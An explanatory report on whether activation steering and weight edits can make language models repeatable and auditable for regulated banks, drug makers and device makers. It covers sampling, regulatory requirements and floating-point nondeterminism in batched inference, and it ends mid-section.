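# Can stochastic language models be made auditable and repeatable through internal edits?

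## What an internal edit is, and what repeatable and auditable mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers can change its behaviour by rewriting its instructions, by training it further, or by checking its answers before anyone acts on them. They can also make an internal edit, which is a deliberate change to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or to its weights (the parameters it stores from training). Researchers first used internal edits mostly to learn how models work. Some developers and vendors now offer them to banks, drug makers and other regulated firms as a way to make a model's behaviour repeatable and auditable.

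Judging that offer requires knowing roughly how a model arrives at an answer and how "repeatable", "auditable" and "guaranteed" differ. To illustrate both, suppose a bank uses a language model to sort loan files. The model reads each file and labels it "approve", "decline" or "refer". A "refer" label sends the file to a human underwriter.

### From a loan file to a label

The software first cuts the file's text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model computes an activation, or hidden state, for each token position, and a stack of layers transforms these activations in turn. Within the layers, attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. By the last layer, the activation at the final position can therefore reflect the income figure on page one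 as well as the closing line.

The model uses that final activation to compute a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own list of weights and a constant. The model multiplies the activation by the weights entry by entry, sums the results and adds the constant. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with an activation of only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and four candidate tokens. If we replace their customer-support labels with loan labels, "approve" has the weights (2.0, 1.0) and the constant 0, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. "Decline" scores 1.35, "refer" 1.0 and a stray fourth token, "pending", −1.0. Real models do the same calculation with far longer lists.

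The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The $T$ here is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider picks. A low temperature piles probability onto the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. The logits stay the same throughout:

| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
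|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| decline | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| refer | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| pending | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The last step is random by design. In ordinary sampling, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 gives "approve", a draw from there up to 0.839 gives "decline", and so on. Given the same file and the same probabilities, the same model therefore approves the file on most runs and declines it on about one in five.

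The draws are pseudo-random. An algorithm generates them from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed produces the same series of draws. So a sampled answer can repeat exactly, as long as everything before the draw repeats.

Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. People also call this temperature 0. The temperature formula would divide by zero at that setting, so most software treats it as a request for greedy decoding. The output can still vary because the logits can shift slightly from run to run, for instance with the other requests a server is processing at the same time. If "approve" and "refer" have nearly equal logits, a tiny shift can change which one the software picks.

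After picking a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. If the bank wants reasons along with the label, a different word early in the reasons becomes part of the input to every later step and may lead to a different label. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Many users of the strongest commercial models cannot select greedy decoding (temperature 0). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not support, though some smaller models in the family do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, and its *Migration guide* says Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value except the default. A bank that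 requires temperature 0 therefore has to use a smaller or older model, or run one itself.

### Two families of internal edit

Activation steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Usually an engineer adds a steering vector, a direction computed from contrasting examples. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2023 that took the difference between a model's activations on two opposing prompts. Later work averaged these differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. In the toy example, adding (−1.2, 1.0) to the final activation raises "refer" to 1.4 and lowers "approve" to 1.1, so "refer" now ranks first.

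An edit can also strengthen, weaken or reverse existing activations instead of adding vectors to them, as Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) did in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. On simple tests, such as making GPT-2 models switch between a true and a false capital city, this worked about as well as adding vectors and needed far fewer adjustable numbers.

A weight edit is a lasting change to selected stored parameters, made without full retraining. If an engineer changes the toy weights for "refer" from (0.5, 1.0) to (2.5, 1.0), the logit for "refer" on this file rises to 3.0 and overtakes the logit for "approve". The new weights apply to every later file until someone changes them back.

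The two families are closely related. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes an activation update as a weight update restricted to a single direction, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses steering vectors to derive edits to individual components of a model. But a weight edit changes the model file and steering does not, so an auditor who checks only the file would miss steering. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) count easy removal among steering's advantages, but warn that changes applied while the model is running make it harder to establish who or what was responsible for a deployed system's behaviour.

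Suppose the bank wants every applicant with a thin credit history to go to an underwriter. It could add that instruction to the prompt, which changes the model's input. It could retrain the model on correctly labeled files, usually through full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. It could add a filter after the model that changes "approve" to "refer" and leaves the input and computation unchanged. Or it could make an internal edit. All four may give the same label on any one file. The line between editing and retraining is somewhat blurry, since some fine-tuning methods freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on.

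### What the three words mean

Repeatability means that the same declared input and configuration give the same output. They must be declared because a rerun is a fair test only if someone wrote down what to hold fixed: the file, the prompt, the model version, the decoding settings, and any edit. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "repeatability" when researchers can reliably repeat their own computation, and "reproducibility" when an independent group gets the same result with the original materials. An outside examiner who reruns the bank's own model would be testing for reproducibility.

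"Same output" also needs a definition. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested agents, meaning models that can call other software, on made-up financial cases. On one data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Whether that system is repeatable therefore depends on whether one compares decisions or tool calls. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, settle this in advance by defining a function π that keeps only the properties later steps of the process use. They treat two results $y$ and $y'$ as equivalent when π($y$) = π($y'$). If the bank's next step uses only the label, π keeps the label and drops the wording, but if the applicant receives the reasons in a letter, π should also keep the reasons.

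Measured agreement also depends on the number of reruns. Khatchadourian imagines a system that gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three independent runs of this system would all agree 73% of the time, while eight runs of the same system would all agree about 43% of the time. A vendor's report of perfect agreement over three runs is therefore weak evidence that a system is repeatable.

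Auditability means that a third party can establish from records what ran, who changed it and why, and can check those records. For each step that uses a model, Mandl and colleagues would fix and record the prompt, model version, decoding settings and any tool permissions before the run. They would then keep the starting state, the path the run took, the result of the acceptance check and the resulting state. For the loan model, the records also have to include the edit.

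Checking the records is easy to neglect. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) took 48 finished runs whose decisions and tool calls had agreed perfectly and deleted calls from the logs, removing the first call in one version and all calls in another. Agreement stayed perfect because every repeat had lost the same entries, and the damaged logs still passed a format check. A check for required tool names caught 24 of the 48 in each version. Comparison with a second record, which the software had made as it carried out each call, caught all 48. Without an independent record to compare against, an auditor may have no way to tell that a consistent, well-formatted log is wrong.

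A guarantee is a statement, backed by proof or enforcement, that a behaviour holds for all inputs in a stated set. For example, "No file without an income statement can leave this system with the label approve" is a guarantee if proof or enforcement backs it, whereas "The model referred every thin-credit file in our test" is only a measurement. There are too many possible loan files to test them all, just as there are too many possible continuations, so trying every input can establish a guarantee only for a very small set.

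### How the three come apart

A system can repeat a wrong answer exactly, as Khatchadourian points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*. If the loan model misreads a monthly income as a weekly one, greedy decoding may well help it approve the same unaffordable loan every time. One setup in that study, a text-only version of IBM's Granite 3.3, gave the same recorded decision in all eight runs on each of 50 compliance alerts, without ever consulting a sanctions list, a customer profile or a risk score. Some of that agreement may have come from the test software rather than the model, because the software filled in "investigate" when it found no valid label in an output, and the logs did not mark where it had done so.

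A system can also vary and still be fully auditable. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic financial cases in July 2026 and kept every tool call with its inputs and results. Among the cases with complete records, decisions agreed across runs at rates of 95% for Terra and 94% for Sonnet, but full paths agreed at only 52% and 45%. A reviewer can use the logs to see where the runs diverged. In one case, Sonnet's search terms for the history of earlier fixes varied slightly between runs. One run found nothing, while the other two found an entry covering 50 similar cases. All three runs reached the same decision, but on different evidence. For the bank, the equivalent would be a file that comes back "refer" on Monday and "approve" on Tuesday, with records good enough to explain both.

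A system can also be repeatable and logged without any assurance about how it will handle the next input. *DFAH-Bench* includes a simpler task, matching internal records against external ones in a fixed workflow of four tools. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, ran each case eight times. The decision, text and tool path repeated exactly on all 50 cases for Gemma and on the 49 with valid records for Qwen. Repeatability can hardly be better than that, but the result covers only those cases. If the bank's model did as well on its test files, the bank would still have no proof of how the model would handle an applicant with two employers and a foreign address.

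Conversely, a hard rule placed after the model could block every approval above a set amount even if the model's labels and reasons varied from run to run and nothing was logged. Mandl and colleagues base their whole scheme on a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting the result of a step, while the work inside the step may vary.

The three properties are related, though. A guarantee that every file without an income statement gets "refer" implies that the label repeats on those files, and someone might prove repeatability itself for a stated set of inputs. But each property needs its own evidence: reruns under fixed conditions for repeatability, records that an outsider can check for auditability, and a proof or an enforcement mechanism for a guarantee. Steering the loan model towards "refer", or rewriting some of its weights, changes how the model computes its scores. Which of the three properties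 can such an edit provide, and which must come from elsewhere?

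## Setting the requirement: what regulated users must be able to show

A bank has to know what its supervisors will want to see before it can work out what an internal edit can supply. Few rules require a model to produce identical text on every run. Most of those that matter to banks, drug makers and device makers concern records, system changes and measured performance. Several of the best-known regulatory texts are non-binding or unfinished, or don't cover language models.

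### Four levels of repeatability

"The same output" can mean four things, and a bank can test for each of them.

Bit-exact replay is the strictest requirement. A rerun has to reproduce every number the model computes, down to the last binary digit, so an examiner compares the logits as well as the words. Same text is looser because only the tokens have to match. If the logit for "approve" is 2.5000 in one run and 2.4999 in the next, the rerun fails bit-exact replay, but it can still pass as same text because greedy decoding may pick "approve" both times.

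"Same decision" means that outputs have to match only in the part that Mandl and colleagues' function π keeps. For the loan model, that part is usually the label.

A stable error rate is measured across many files. The bank runs the model on a test set with known correct labels and checks that the share it gets wrong stays under a limit fixed beforehand. A model can pass this check even if its decisions on individual files change from run to run. If it mislabels 50 of 1,000 files on Monday and a different 50 on Tuesday, the error rate is 5% on both days, but 100 files have changed label. A model that repeats every decision exactly can also fail, because its error rate on real applications may rise when the economy changes or a new type of applicant appears.

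### US banks: the main guidance leaves language models out

SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on the risks of relying on quantitative models, was the standard US reference from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) joined them in issuing it.

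The Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the new guidance, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". A loan model built on a language model is therefore not covered. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance omits. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and a bank will not face criticism solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

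The agencies' definition of "model" excludes "deterministic rule-based processes", but only software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank cannot qualify a language model for this exclusion by setting its temperature to 0, because it is still a generative model. A fixed rule that blocks approvals above a set amount probably does qualify.

A bank may still borrow the approach of SR 26-2 for its loan model, since it probably applies that approach to its older credit models. The Federal Reserve describes validating a model before first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it against performance thresholds that the bank sets. How often to validate depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, and an internal edit would count as a change. The principles also apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor withholds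 the code. Following this approach amounts to showing that the model's error rate is stable. A lender would naturally test this by tracking how many approved borrowers default, and the wording of the model's reasons would hardly matter.

In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", which would gather comments but create no rules. The request was still only planned when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) came out in July, and it does not appear in the OCC's list of 2026 bulletins up to 13 November. The FDIC published a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

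### What bank examiners may ask instead

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is permissive, in that a bank "may" document one thing and "could" consider another. The framework is best read as a list of questions examiners are likely to ask.

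The requirement depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top risk tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, "High". The loan model might fall into either tier. It is making credit decisions if an "approve" label releases the money, but it is closer to assisting an underwriter if one reviews every label and can overrule it in practice.

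Under the OCC's framework, variation between runs is a reason for more testing but apparently does not rule a system out. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when outputs are nondeterministic, or when updates, prompts or a third party's modifications change how a system behaves. An internal edit is a modification of this sort, so a bank that removed all variation between runs would still have reason to validate again after each edit.

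The OCC also suggests that banks state a system's purpose and limits in testable terms, and review them after a material change. For example, "The model labels every file with fewer than two credit accounts 'refer'" is much easier to test than "The model handles thin-credit applicants prudently", and an engineer can use it as the goal of an edit. Mayer Brown adds that the OCC may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

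In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the three federal agencies were asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" among the practical considerations it draws from the framework. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a similar guide for state examiners in September. The National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) describes it as discretionary, with no new legal duties.

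If a vendor makes the edit, guidance on third parties matters too. In September, the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the new text would match the depth of a bank's checks to the risk of each relationship and would not set enforceable standards. The OCC announced on 13 November that it was extending the comment period, so the proposal is not final.

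The binding requirements come mostly from older statutes. The OCC says AI "does not change the bank's underlying legal obligations". One of these obligations is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons for the refusal. The Legal 500 reports that the OCC's method for rating risk includes whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such a notice.

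None of the four levels of repeatability meets this duty, and an internal edit could make it harder to meet. Suppose the bank steers the model towards "decline" for applicants with thin credit histories, and the model then writes that the applicant's income is too low. The label and the letter may be identical on every run, but the letter gives the wrong reason.

### Medicines: a draft that does ask for identical outputs

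Drug makers in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules on how to make and check medicines. In July 2025, a draft annex on AI went out for consultation in the EU and through PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates. The PIC/S draft, *Annex 22*, covers models used in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

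The draft applies only to static, deterministic models. A static model does not adapt during use by taking in new data. A deterministic model, "when given identical inputs", will "provide identical outputs". Models that might not do so "should not be used" in critical applications. The next paragraph begins "Following the above" and rules out generative AI and large language models by name.

A vendor might argue from those three words that if the drafters excluded language models because their outputs vary, a model that always gives the same output for the same input should qualify. That is a fair criticism of the drafters' reasoning, but the text excludes the whole class and makes no exception for greedy decoding or edited models. The draft allows language models for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

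The draft also doesn't specify how closely outputs must match to count as identical. Its usual example is a model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject", where "identical" most naturally means the same decision. But the draft also calls for confidence scores to be logged during testing where applicable, and an inspector could reasonably expect those to repeat too. The definition doesn't mention the numbers inside the model, so it doesn't require bit-exact replay.

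The rest of the draft would matter a good deal to anyone editing a model that it did cover:

- A manufacturer would have to document any change to the model or the surrounding system and decide whether to retest. It would have to justify fully any decision not to. Steering would count as a change to the system.
- The data used to test a model must play no part in developing it. The contrasting examples behind a steering vector would therefore have to stay out of the test set.
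- The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and the test set and its subgroups must be large enough to measure this with adequate confidence.
- During testing, the system should record which features contributed to a decision. The PIC/S glossary defines a feature as a pattern in the data, such as a mark on a tablet. Researchers who edit models use the same word for a direction in activation space, and a list of those would not obviously satisfy an inspector.

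Annex 22 is not yet a rule. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) found in August that no final text had replaced the draft. A version of the guide updated on 19 October still describes Annex 22 as a draft. The position on language models may also change. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* (2026) reports that respondents had favoured allowing generative AI, and that the European Medicines Agency was reconsidering its position and had scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to Scilife, a software vendor, the agency's inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, and the 2011 version of Annex 11 governs computerised systems until a revised version takes effect.

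### The EU AI Act: consistent performance, logs and modifications

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. If the bank lends to people in the EU, its loan model must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

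Article 15 comes closest to a repeatability requirement. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. Of the four levels, this corresponds to a stable error rate, so the system doesn't have to give identical answers. The provider (usually the developer) must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use.

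Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically, including events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, here the bank, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer where other law requires it. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records they already hold under financial services law. None of these articles requires that running the model again produce the same words.

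The rule on substantial modification probably matters most for internal edits. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial change requires a new assessment. Under Article 25, a bank that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties.

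Whether an edit is substantial depends on its effect and on what the provider planned, not on its size in the model file. Changing a few weights could be substantial if the model then misjudges self-employed applicants much more often, while a larger edit might not be if the provider described and assessed it in advance. A bank that buys a compliant model and then steers it should find out whether its edit is substantial before the edit goes live.

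### Medical devices: approval for changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned changes more directly. A device maker normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 amendment to US law, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new submission for each.

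In its final December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the specific modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance is non-binding, but the authorised plan sets the limits of what the maker may do without going back to the agency.

An internal edit could in principle fit. For example, the maker of a device that uses a model to flag urgent findings in radiology reports might plan a weight edit to reduce missed findings in reports from a new type of scanner. The plan would name the layers to be changed and set maximum rates of missed findings and false alarms on a fresh test set. That looks like the kind of specific, testable modification the FDA has in mind. A plan to "steer the model as needed" almost certainly would not fit, because nobody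 could verify it in advance. The device must also keep its intended use. Here again, the maker must show that measured performance stays within limits set beforehand, but there is no general requirement that the model produce the same text each time.

### Which level the loan file needs

For the bank's loan model, the rules line up as follows. The last two rows cover other industries and are there for comparison.

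| Rule | Binding? | Level it comes closest to | What the firm has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No, and excludes generative AI | Stable error rate | Validation, outcomes and monitoring, if the bank borrows the approach |
| OCC examiner framework | No | Stable error rate | Testable limits, repeated testing, usable records |
| US adverse action notices | Yes | None | The true reasons for a refusal |
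| EU AI Act | Yes, from its start date | Stable error rate | Declared accuracy, logs, assessment of substantial modifications |
| Draft Annex 22 | Not yet, and excludes language models | Same decision | Identical outputs for identical inputs |
| FDA change control plan | Yes, once authorised | Stable error rate | Planned changes that pass tests set in advance |

Measuring an error rate reliably takes a lot of test data. If the model gets 5% of 1,000 test files wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. If only 100 of those files have thin credit histories, and the model also gets 5% of them wrong, the margin for that group is about 4.3 points, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 9%. The bank's edit is aimed at this group, so the bank would need many more such files to tell whether the edit helped.

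The bank should probably aim for same decision as well, although none of the rules that apply to it states this explicitly. If the model samples its labels, as in the toy example, its error rate over thousands of files might be steady, but an applicant could reasonably complain on learning that a second run would have approved the loan. Same text is useful if the model's reasons go straight into a letter, but a bank can often avoid needing it by storing the letter it sent.

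No rule in the table requires bit-exact replay. It is mainly useful for checking the records. If an applicant disputes a decision from March, a log of the input, output, model version and edit should let the bank reconstruct it in October, but a record can look complete and be wrong, as Khatchadourian's damaged logs showed. A replay that matches every number is strong evidence that the recorded model and edit produce the recorded answer. Whether that evidence justifies the cost of exact replay is an engineering decision for the bank.

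Some of the pressure to do more than regulators require comes from companies and advisers. In a consultation response published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Certavixx Technologies called the absence of a standard, time-stamped evidence record "a risk in its own right". The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including approvals, overrides and system changes. This is sensible advice, and an edit to the model counts as a system change. But a bank that writes this record-keeping into a contract should label it as the bank's own choice. The bank should also ask any vendor who says the law requires deterministic output to cite the specific paragraph.

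## Finding where run-to-run variation comes from

Suppose the bank sends the same loan file to its model twice and gets "approve" on Monday and "refer" on Tuesday. The bank should find the cause before it edits the model, because an edit won't help if a colleague changed the prompt on Monday night. The likely causes are sampling, a changed input, a changed model, and small numerical differences inside the serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. It makes sense to check them in that order, since the numerical differences are the hardest to trace and usually have the smallest effect.

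*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives rough estimates of run-to-run variation in two older models. At temperature 0, repeating the same prompt exactly produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the prompts raised those figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

### Sampling, inputs and model version

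To rule out sampling, the bank should check the request its software actually sent. A temperature of 0 in the bank's settings does not rule out sampling if the provider ignores the setting or the model does not accept it. A fixed seed repeats only the random draw, so the output can still change. In the earlier example, any draw below 0.637 gave "approve". If a numerical difference moves that boundary to 0.636, a repeated draw of 0.6365 gives "decline". Sampling code can also have bugs. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a fault that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which a miscompiled sampling routine caused anomalies in Claude's output only at certain batch sizes.

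Changed inputs are easy to miss because the model receives more than the loan file. The application may add a hidden system prompt, today's date, the customer's history, a list of tools and passages from a document search. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if any of these differ, the second call is not a repeat of the first. The order of the retrieved passages also matters. Khatchadourian and Franco kept it constant by sorting passages by relevance score, then by section of the filing, then by passage identifier, so that tied passages always appeared in the same order.

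A simple check is to log a hash of the complete input. A hash is a short code that changes if any character of the input changes. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) logged one for every prompt in their study of kidney medicines, *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*. If Monday's and Tuesday's hashes match, the bank can move on to checking the model.

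A provider may update a model without changing its name, and several companies may host the same open model with different software. Yeh and colleagues therefore recorded which company answered each of their 1,200 calls. Some providers also return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration used to produce an answer. A new fingerprint suggests that something has changed, but you can't rule out a change just because the fingerprint is the same. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, a survey of language models for extracting medical information, cites experiments where responses differed under the same fingerprint.

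### Why the order of addition matters

If the same tokens go into the same weights, with greedy decoding, and the answers still differ, the remaining suspect is arithmetic. Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three decimal digits, for example, 1,004 becomes 1,000 and 1,008 becomes 1,010. Now add 1,000, 4 and 4:

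- (1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because the two 4s together are large enough to count.

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, gives a list of eight numbers that can produce 102 different sums, depending on the order of addition.

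Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in this format in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. Adding 1.0 before the second small number gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same result.

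A model does a huge number of such additions for each token, and their order depends on the kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Kernels often add in 32 bits and round to 16 only when they store the result, but a slight difference in the 32-bit sum can still change the rounded value.

The order of addition depends on batch size, the number of requests the engine processes together. For example, if a GPU had four cores (real ones have over a hundred) and four requests arrived together, each core could take one request and add up its numbers from start to finish. If one request arrived alone, this method would leave three cores idle, so a fast kernel would split that request's sum into four parts and then add the four subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

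Batch size depends on traffic. A serving engine groups waiting requests, and regroups them as answers finish and new requests arrive. The bank's file might share the GPU with 30 other requests on Monday morning and with none on Tuesday night. Engineers say such a system lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on how many others the engine processes with it. The content of the other requests does not seem to matter. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, often saw a result change with the number of neighbouring requests, but never with the tokens in them.

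### GPUs are mostly not random

A common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues attribute this order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines disagrees with this explanation. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave the same result every time. The order of the additions is unpredictable only if the cores use an "atomic add", an operation in which they add to a shared total as they finish, and Thinking Machines says the kernels that generate text normally do not use it.

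Cankaya's experiments largely support Thinking Machines' explanation. Using ordinary serving software with no special settings, Cankaya fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format, the split across GPUs and the batch size. Repeated runs then matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same GPU model. The exceptions were some language models compressed to integer weights. A compressed Qwen3 8B gave varying results with a kernel that used atomic adds and identical results with another kernel. Yuan and colleagues' experiments do not contradict this, because they compared different configurations instead of rerunning the same one.

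The variation the bank sees therefore usually has a cause that someone can record and reproduce. The output looks random because users cannot see how busy the server was.

### From a rounding step to a different answer

Most numerical differences are far too small to change a word, but they matter when the two highest logits are nearly equal. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a logit can be 20.0 or 20.125 but nothing in between. Suppose the sums before rounding are 20.07 for "approve" and 20.05 for "refer". "Approve" rounds up to 20.125, "refer" rounds down to 20.0, and greedy decoding picks "approve". With a different batch size, the sums might be 20.06 and 20.07. "Approve" then rounds down to 20.0, "refer" rounds up to 20.125, and greedy decoding picks "refer".

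Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a small Qwen model's next-token choices. They ran the same text alone and in a batch of 32 and compared 32,640 choices. In bfloat16, 320 choices changed. In FP16, a 16-bit format with three more significant binary digits than bfloat16, 45 changed, and in FP32 none did. The smallest difference they saw in the gap between the top two logits was eight times larger in bfloat16 than in FP16, which matches the three-digit difference in precision. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing in any format, so batching was the cause.

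Even a small chance of each token changing adds up over a long answer. If each token changes with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ tokens stay the same is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.1%, a 500-token answer stays identical about 61% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 37%. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed with batch size across five models and three sets of maths and coding problems. Even at 0.3%, a 500-token answer would stay identical only about 22% of the time.

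The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to change, although nearly all changes happen at near-ties. It can still predict the average well. On school maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 changed tokens in about 30,000, or roughly 0.66%. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 54% of answers averaging 119 tokens would differ somewhere, and they measured 53.8%.

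Chu and colleagues found no sign that rounding errors build up as an answer gets longer. They tracked the difference in the model's stored intermediate results between runs, which showed no upward trend before the first changed token. At that token, the difference for Llama 3.1 8B jumped to more than 40 times its earlier level. A long answer therefore seems more likely to change mainly because it has more tokens that could change. In the loan model, one or two token choices settle the label if it comes first, but if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, a change in any of them could lead to a different label.

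### Two experiments on whole answers

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens. It produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers split further after that, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. When Thinking Machines switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batching caused the variation.

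That experiment repeated one prompt, but in *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested 350 requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They first ran each request alone through Llama 3.1 8B to get a reference answer of 512 tokens. Then they sent the same requests again at six per second, so that the engine batched them as in normal service, and compared the answers token by token. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched in full. For most requests, almost no tokens matched between the first mismatch and the next.

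The model generates each token from the ones before it, so after one token changes, it is continuing a different text. But a token-by-token comparison probably exaggerates how much the meaning drifts. If the second answer contains one extra word, everything after it shifts by one place and counts as a mismatch, even if the wording is otherwise the same. The comparison also counts "Queens" and "New York City" as a mismatch, although both are correct.

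### Other things that change the sums

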